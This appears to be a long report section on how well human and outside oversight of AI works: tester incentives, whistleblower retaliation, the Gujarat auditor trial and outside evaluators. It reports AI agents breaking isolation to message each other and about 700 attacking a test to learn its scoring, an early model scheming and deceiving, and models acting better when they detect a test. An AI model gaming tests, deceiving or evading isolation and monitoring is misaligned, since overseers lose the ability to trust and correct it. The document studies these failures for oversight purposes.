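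Staff can also notice a problem before the formal tests cover it. OpenAI noticed agents communicating with other agents that belonged to the same user during internal testing, but none of the measurements it published with Astra cover this behaviour. Anthropic had another of its models compare a draft of the safety assessment for Claude Opus 5 with internal discussions. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports suggested that it could pass on those agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to include such settings in future assessments.

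A team whose members have different backgrounds can find more kinds of problem. In tests of Opus 5 before release, staff mentioned its condescending tone and sudden changes of language, while outside users noticed that it sometimes did less than they had asked. Anthropic didn't list either group's complaints among the main themes for the other. It doesn't explain the difference, but the two groups probably gave the model different kinds of work and had different expectations.

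Adding a different kind of expertise to a test team can help more than adding specialists of the same kind. In an invented example, ten security specialists examine the same outputs, and each recognises 40% of security faults but only 1% of cases in which the model manipulates a user. If their judgements are independent, together they will recognise 99.4% of the security faults but only about 10% of the manipulation cases. Replacing two of them with psychologists who recognise 40% of the manipulation cases and no security faults lowers the team's recognition of security faults only to 98.3% and raises its recognition of manipulation to 67%. Real testers' judgements overlap, particularly if they have the same training, so the last few specialists in a uniform team may add even less than this calculation implies.

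A diverse test team does not help if everyone receives the same narrow instructions. Psychologists asked only to check for illegal advice may pay little attention to flattery. A developer can reduce this problem by assigning some testers specific risks and letting others explore freely.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved also complained that they lacked resources and that tests were less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who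 said this was a time to be "more cautious, not less".

A developer can run thousands of automated evaluations at once, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. Time matters more for manual testing. If ten testers can each examine 100 outputs a day, they will examine 5,000 in a working week and have at most a 39% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure. In six months, they could examine more than 100,000 and would almost certainly see it. They would also have time to investigate odd results and design new tests in response.

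Some failures cannot appear in a short test. If an agent goes wrong only after three weeks of continuous work, a team with three days to test it won't see the failure, however many copies of the agent it runs. annawang (2026) argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models increasingly have such problems, which involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents. The post proposes a legally required minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which a developer may use a new model internally only for safety testing.

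Short testing periods continued after 2025. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them. Partly because of the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o failure, which came about two weeks after the Financial Times report, to missing evaluations and its own reading of the evidence, not to a lack of time. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models before release. By November 2026, it was describing a slower process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. It says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training,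 and that these requirements slow its releases.

Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, also said that the company had tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer than earlier models and had used more evaluations, including new types, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. These are the companies' own descriptions, and both companies were under pressure to show more caution after the incidents of that summer. Anthropic's new evaluations may help more than the extra time if they cover problems that its earlier ones did not, because running the same tests for longer increases n but does not help testers catch a failure they would not recognise.

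## Do testers and operators have reason to look hard and object?

A longer test period helps only if testers use it to look closely and then report what they find. Close checking takes effort that an employer can rarely see, and an objection may delay a release, annoy a manager or turn out to be mistaken. A company can also encourage close checking but discourage reporting, for example by paying well for careful work and punishing anyone who brings bad news.

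### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus b for each error she catches. Checking an item takes time and effort that she values at c, and a share p of the items contain an error, which she always finds if she looks. She then earns pb per check on average, so the bonus repays her effort only if pb ≥ c. If c is 10 cents, the bonus must be at least $10 when one item in 100 is wrong, and at least $1,000 when one in 10,000 is.

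A $1,000 bonus costs the employer only 10 cents per item on average, because the employer pays it for only one item in 10,000. But the employer must know that the AI was wrong and that the reviewer corrected it. Many employers instead pay a reward when the final result is correct. A reviewer who approves everything collects that reward on nearly every item, and checking raises her chance of collecting it by only one in 10,000. To give her the same incentive to check, the reward must also be $1,000, but the employer now pays it almost every time.

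| Share of items with an error | Bonus needed per caught error | Average cost per item of that bonus | Average cost per item of paying for correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $0.10 | $100 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $0.10 | $1,000 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates their result in a more general model. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into each item. Effort costs her c(e), and each extra bit costs at least as much as the last. She catches an error with probability q(e). The employer can't observe her effort and pays her according to which final results are correct. A final result is correct with probability 1 − p(1 −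 q(e)). When p is tiny, this is close to 1 however much effort she makes.

To keep the reviewer's effort above any fixed level, the employer must raise the expected pay per item at least in proportion to 1/p, as in the last column of the table. This holds for a flat reward per correct item, even if the employer checks only a random sample. A more elaborate scheme, such as a prize for a perfect batch, might slow the growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, it rises at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p.

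This result doesn't apply to a bonus for caught errors, because that bonus also depends on whether the AI was wrong. But at an error rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who checks 100 items a day for 250 days will meet 2.5 errors on average. She has an 8% chance of meeting none, in which case a year of careful checking earns her nothing extra. With $1,000 at stake, she also has a reason to report doubtful faults as real ones. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted, since the employer decides how common those are.

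The employer may have good reason to want the checks. If a missed error costs a company $1 million and the error rate is 0.01%, each check prevents $100 of expected damage for 10 cents of effort. But the reviewer makes the effort and the company gets the benefit. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists three ways a rational company might respond: delay adopting the AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) found in an earlier model that an organisation may invest less in making its AI reliable if it wants its staff to make an effort.

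In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about pay and effort. Real reviewers rarely know the rate, but some evidence suggests that they relax when an AI seems good. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to a summary by the writer Ethan Mollick, which Collins quotes, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. The HBS AI Institute quotes Dell'Acqua describing such workers as "falling asleep at the wheel". The recruiters may have judged that checking wasn't worth the effort, but automation bias could produce the same behaviour even if they never weighed the effort.

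Extra pay can also lead people to put effort into the wrong items. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same bonus on every item lowered the joint accuracy of people and AI, while a bonus targeted at the items where human judgement was most valuable raised it. To use a targeted bonus, an employer must know beforehand where people do better than the AI, which is feasible for a known weakness but not for errors that nobody can predict.

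### Pride and liability

People also check because they care about doing their job well. Whether this motive lasts when the AI is very reliable depends on what they take pride in. A radiologist who enjoys catching the tool's mistakes gets that satisfaction less often as the tool improves, just as a bonus for catching them would become rarer. But if she would be ashamed to sign a report on a scan she hadn't read, she has the same reason to read every scan however good the tool becomes. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' model can't settle this because it leaves out such motives.

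Liability gives the reviewer a reason to catch errors, and the sums can be far larger than any bonus. If a missed error would cost her $1 million in damages, a check at an error rate of 0.01% saves her $100 on average, which easily justifies 10 cents' worth of effort. In practice, an employer or insurer often pays, which weakens her incentive. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model how to share liability between the user of an AI and the manufacturer, which decides how accurate to make it. Making the user fully liable would encourage checking but give the manufacturer less reason to prevent errors.

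### What a tester risks by objecting

A tester who finds a possible fault has to decide whether to report it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a fault that would do $100 million of damage to the company. The company should investigate, because the expected damage is $10 million and delaying the release to investigate would cost $5 million. But raising the alarm would cost the tester the equivalent of $20,000 in goodwill and promotion prospects. If she says nothing and the fault exists, there is a one-in-five chance that somebody traces it to her and she loses $50,000. Her expected loss from staying silent is therefore $1,000, much less than the $20,000 she would lose by reporting the fault.

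Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, which affects whether they gain financially by objecting. A tester with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if a delay lowers their value by 1%. But if the fault would cut their value by 20%, a 10% chance of it costs her $40,000 on average, so she has a financial reason to object. Her shares give her no such reason if the fault mainly harms outsiders who never learn what caused it.

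She may also appear to be mistaken even when the fault is real. If the fault is rare, colleagues who repeat her test may not see it and may conclude that she imagined it. If the company fixes the fault before release, the damage never happens, and the delay is the only visible result of her objection. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were in an even weaker position, because the other test results contradicted them.

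Keeping quiet about a serious fault can hurt a tester in ways that are hard to put in dollars. She may have to live with having let people come to harm, and if her notes show that she knew, her reputation may suffer more than it would have from a false alarm. These consequences are uncertain and would come later, whereas if she speaks up, she may face an angry manager the same afternoon.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

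Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

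OpenAI denies the allegations. It said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had published and would still bring in outside evaluators. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a spokesperson who said an investigation had confirmed the breaches. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation that allegedly received it, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule but OpenAI would have been more lenient with less outspoken staff.

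Their former colleagues have to decide what to do without knowing either. The three warned in their letter that the dismissals were having a chilling effect. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the break-in, so some contact with outside evaluators was acceptable. An employee who is unsure where the limit is can stay safe by saying less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for every dismissal.

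In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in a California state court. He claims xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that his efforts to add guardrails made him a target for the company's leaders. A short Russian report, Ferra.ru's *Инженера компании Маска уволили за предупреждение о риске ИИ* (2026), adds that he lost his job in September 2025, just before he was due to give senior managers a presentation on AI safety. These are only Kim's claims, and Ferra.ru notes that the companies had not commented.

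Neither case shows how often AI companies punish staff who object, because objections that managers accept rarely become public. But employees hear about the dismissals, and a few well-known ones may influence them more than many objections that were quietly accepted.

### What the law protects

US law offers AI workers only partial protection. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law, would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It went to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's page on the bill still listed it there in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups support it. Grassley's committee also says that AI companies'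 alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages current and former employees from coming forward.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities or to a superior. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

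The Act defines catastrophe narrowly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This part of the Act probably wouldn't cover a tester who reports that a model flatters its users. The list of people an employee may report to also omits outside evaluators, so the Act might not protect someone who takes a concern to an organisation such as METR.

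Even a broad law would remove only some of the tester's risks. She could get compensation for losing her job, but not easily for a manager who stops inviting her to meetings. Compensation also comes slowly. If Ferra.ru's date is right, Kim filed his suit about nine months after his dismissal. An anonymous channel may be more useful in a small team, though colleagues can often guess who saw the problem.

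### Whose interests do overseers serve?

Most overseers never openly conflict with their employer, but they may adopt its priorities without thinking of it as a choice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment on discrimination in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this.

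The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" AI left out both inputs.

The researchers then had 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking act as employers or lenders in the summer of 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

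Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women instead of men, and also against Italian applicants. So human oversight did not prevent the AI's bias from affecting the outcome, even though the overseers knew about the risk.

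Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they were not simply accepting its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice and rely on one's own judgement. People also tended to choose the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, and this tendency was equally strong with either AI and with no AI.

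The pay scheme may partly explain this. Participants were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and nothing for being fair, so they had no financial reason to correct the generic AI. But money can't be the whole explanation, because most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. This is a reason to doubt models that assume overseers respond only to pay.

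The evidence on company norms comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), lists among its main findings that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary those norms, and 13 volunteers can't show how common the behaviour is. A follow-up could tell some participants that their company values fairness and others that it values profit, then compare how often each group overrides the AI.

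### Blame without control

When an automated system causes harm, the blame often falls on the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

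One often-cited example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who in 2018 became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nobody can respond that quickly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which was testing the car, but they charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver might have braked without any warning. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and Uber had given her the kind of monotonous monitoring task that people do badly.

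The EDPS says that organisations should not use a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering automation bias between companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them.

The threat of blame, like liability, can make an overseer look harder. But if she can't see the relevant evidence or doesn't have time to use it, looking harder won't help, and the threat can only change how readily she objects. Suppose she expects blame M for letting a real problem through and blame W for stopping something harmless. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she should object whenever the probability of a problem is above W/(M + W). When M is nine times W, she will object to anything over 10%, so many of her stops may be needless. When W is nine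 times M, she will approve anything less than 90% likely to be a problem.

The second pattern is defensive approval, in which the overseer agrees with the machine because that is easier to justify afterwards. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later turns out to have been correct. A doctor who makes a mistake by following the tool can say that she followed the hospital's procedure, but she has to defend her own judgement if the mistake was to override it.

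Record-keeping can unintentionally push overseers to approve the AI's output to protect themselves. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they recommend that organisations review and monitor overrides. This would expose biased decisions, but if overseers have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the AI, approving becomes the safer choice. The report also recommends auditing the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, which would reveal careless approvals as well as bad overrides.

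## Are outside evaluators more dependable?

Outside evaluators don't need the developer's goodwill to keep their jobs or get promoted, so they should find it easier to deliver bad news than the developer's own testers do. But a developer still has influence over evaluators if it chooses them, pays them or decides whether to invite them back. The best experimental evidence on how much this influence matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

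### Auditors paid by the polluter

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator could fine or close a factory that broke pollution limits.

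The system's rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

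Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a trial that changed this system in 2009 and 2010 for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The researchers paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings were. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

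Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings in both groups of factories. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors', using the researchers' estimates. The last row assumes every violation an auditor reported was real, so it gives the highest catch rate the auditors could have had.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
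| Readings over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

Auditors under the old system therefore failed to report at least 65% of violations, and lack of skill doesn't explain it. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one. They could detect violations equally well in both groups of factories, but only the new system gave them good reason to report them.

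Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the readings of a few very dirty factories are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest reports probably changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but seldom did so when a factory was slightly over it.

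The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

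### What would carry over to AI?

The common pool is probably the easiest part to copy. AI developers could pay into a fund that hires evaluators, so no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing one company.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers is harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms measuring the same pollutants with the same equipment, so one could easily replace another. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, they have different specialities, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI, but with so few evaluators, a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again.

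Repeat checks would work for some AI tests. A second team can run the same hacking exercise on the same model and see whether it gets a similar success rate. A judgement that a model's reasoning looks deceptive is much harder to check, because no instrument gives the right answer. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they might learn to report what most people in the field would report. That would discourage an evaluator from reporting a fault that everyone else has missed.

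Gujarat also had numerical legal limits, which determined whether a reading was a violation, and a regulator that could close a factory. Most dangers from AI have no such limits, and an outside evaluator usually reports to the company whose model it has examined. However, factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run cleanly that day, and AI models similarly sometimes behave better when they detect a test.

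### Outside tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, and two private organisations, METR and Apollo Research, test AI models that they did not develop. For tests before release, all three depend on the developer to give them the model, and the developer largely decides how long they have it and what else they can see. OpenAI, for example, allowed Apollo only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

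The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own. It says external evaluators can help confirm that internal tests measure a model's capabilities and risks well, and that the findings are robust. This is useful because a team that built a test may not see what it leaves out. But the outsider's job here is to check the developer's work, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

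In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of the model, either to the public or inside the company. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic attributed much of the problem to a fault that it had since largely corrected, and released a later version.

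The version that Apollo warned about never went on sale, but it was an early version that Anthropic might have replaced anyway, so it's hard to tell how much the warning contributed. Apollo's advice also wasn't binding. If Anthropic had disagreed, Apollo could have done little except object publicly, as far as its agreement with Anthropic allowed. The public knows about the warning because Anthropic chose to publish it. Developers who publish such warnings deserve some credit, but readers can't tell how many warnings other developers have received and not published.

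### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

Because of the review's scope, METR's evaluators could explain a good deal about how the agents had behaved, but almost nothing about why people had failed to stop them. OpenAI set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR, including one it had asked METR to add. All seven concerned the agents and their test, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. None covered why OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation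 was explicitly out of scope.

METR does not take payment from developers for such work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed METR to print only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. METR added a statement that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement is a sensible safeguard because it lets evaluators tell readers that something important is missing even when they can't publish it.

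The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The evaluators concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal its solutions. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not remove their main motive for the attack.

Access also improved when METR asked for more. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited the evaluators back twice and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. To test whether the set was complete, the evaluators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one.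 They estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check did not require them to trust OpenAI's selection of records, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

### How dependence on access affects evaluators

METR had no fee to lose, but it depended on OpenAI and other developers for access. In its report, METR acknowledges that its evaluators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and points out that OpenAI was very forthcoming. Even so, its position resembles that of the Gujarat auditors, who needed factories to rehire them. METR's incentive is weaker because it also has a reputation for independence to protect, and nothing in its report suggests that it invented or suppressed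 a finding. The pressure is more likely to affect what an evaluator emphasises, which is hard for readers to detect.

A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because a developer could not respond to criticism by keeping evaluators out next time. Having a third party assign evaluators would help for the same reason. Refusing payment would remove only the financial pressure.

Outsiders also know less about the system they are examining. During their first two visits, the evaluators thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third and last visit. Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers helped them understand the data, but people who worked there every day would have started with much of that knowledge. Still, inside knowledge had not prevented OpenAI's own staff from misjudging the signs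 in June, and outsiders may be quicker to question what insiders have come to regard as normal.

The evaluators also had more material than they could read. Many of the 1,300 records contained several million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading even one of the longer records in full would have left three people with six days no time for anything else.

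The evaluators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the evaluators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not find the model lying, but says it can't rule this out. An evaluator that is independent of a company can thus still depend on that company's model for its account of what happened. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have reduced this problem, provided that OpenAI was willing to let its records leave its premises.

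METR does not consider six days enough for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says finding the root causes of such an incident could take weeks or months and would require deep access. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Quicker, narrower investigations can establish basic facts in the meantime.

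*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper's authors include people from METR and Apollo, who have a professional interest in more auditing. But the grading would make it harder for a company to present a short, narrow audit as proof that its whole operation is safe.

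### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement with outside evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving them permanent access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes this as the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. They would also see internal risk assessments, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, which quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that his company "will do the same".

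Embedded evaluators would overcome several of the limits METR faced. They would already know the company's systems when something went wrong, and would not need to wait for an invitation. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that saw it, and could have asked about it six weeks before the break-in. Asking would have been worthwhile even if the evaluator had no more technical skill than the staff, because the evaluator would have had less reason than the staff to worry about delaying a project.

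After years of sharing an office with a company's staff, though, evaluators with permanent access may begin to see problems as the staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who argued that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest this is too pessimistic, since the same auditors became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so embedded evaluators would be far more exposed to their hosts' way of thinking. This is an argument for moving them between companies every year or two.

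Moving evaluators between companies increases the risk that secrets leak. Evaluators with an employee's access can see unreleased models and trade secrets, so a spy or hacker has one more person to target, and an evaluator who goes from Anthropic to OpenAI could carry secrets to a competitor. A few evaluators add little to the risk from a company's own staff, who already have such access. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by making evaluators work on its premises and request data through its employees, as OpenAI did with METR. But the evaluators then see mostly what employees retrieve for them, so tighter security makes them less able to discover something that the company has not noticed or would rather not discuss.

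The powers described in September let evaluators examine and report, but not stop a training run or a release. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. A company could let evaluators block a release by promising to release nothing without that confirmation. Otherwise, their influence depends on whom they are allowed to tell. A report is much harder to ignore if it goes to the board, a regulator or the public as well as the chief executive. Who sees it is especially important because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so an unfavourable report could cost them a great deal of money.

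The pledges were also voluntary. OpenAI repeated its promise when it defended its dismissal of the three safety researchers. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". An embedded evaluator can tell a developer that something looks wrong, but can't make the developer hold the model back.

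Amodei hopes that good practices will spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. OpenAI immediately promised to match Anthropic's pledge, which fits this theory. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism exists but considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so other companies could copy them and still not be safe. Likewise, if the first company to admit embedded evaluators lets them see little and publish even less, its competitors can match the pledge while giving up almost nothing.

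### Audits, registries and a voluntary accord

Illinois has gone further than these pledges by providing for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. A yearly audit is a reasonable way to check things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own testing rules or keeps adequate records of incidents. But it is poorly suited to stopping a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about two months in 2026, so an annual auditor would usually arrive after the public had been using a model for some time. The report could still lead a regulator or the company to act, and companies that expect an audit may be more careful.

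Gujarat's old system is a warning, because it also required factories by law to submit annual audits and set severe penalties for those that didn't. An audit law can therefore produce many reports that nobody should trust. The law's value depends on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone checks their work.

California's registry of AI auditors addresses who counts as an auditor. A registry can help developers and regulators find qualified auditors, and if its entry requirements are strict, it can keep out firms that would approve anything. But it doesn't give auditors any power to stop a model, and it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Gujarat's regulator certified all the auditors in the trial, yet the same firms produced false reports under one system and far more accurate ones under the other.

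The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee may be the most useful part, since it could let the auditor report to someone above the managers responsible for a release. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps political trouble.

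A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 comes closest to the reformed system in Gujarat. According to The Decoder, it would require qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research that could make the other three worse. The evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for assigning them would prevent companies from seeking out a lenient one. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from use, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft.

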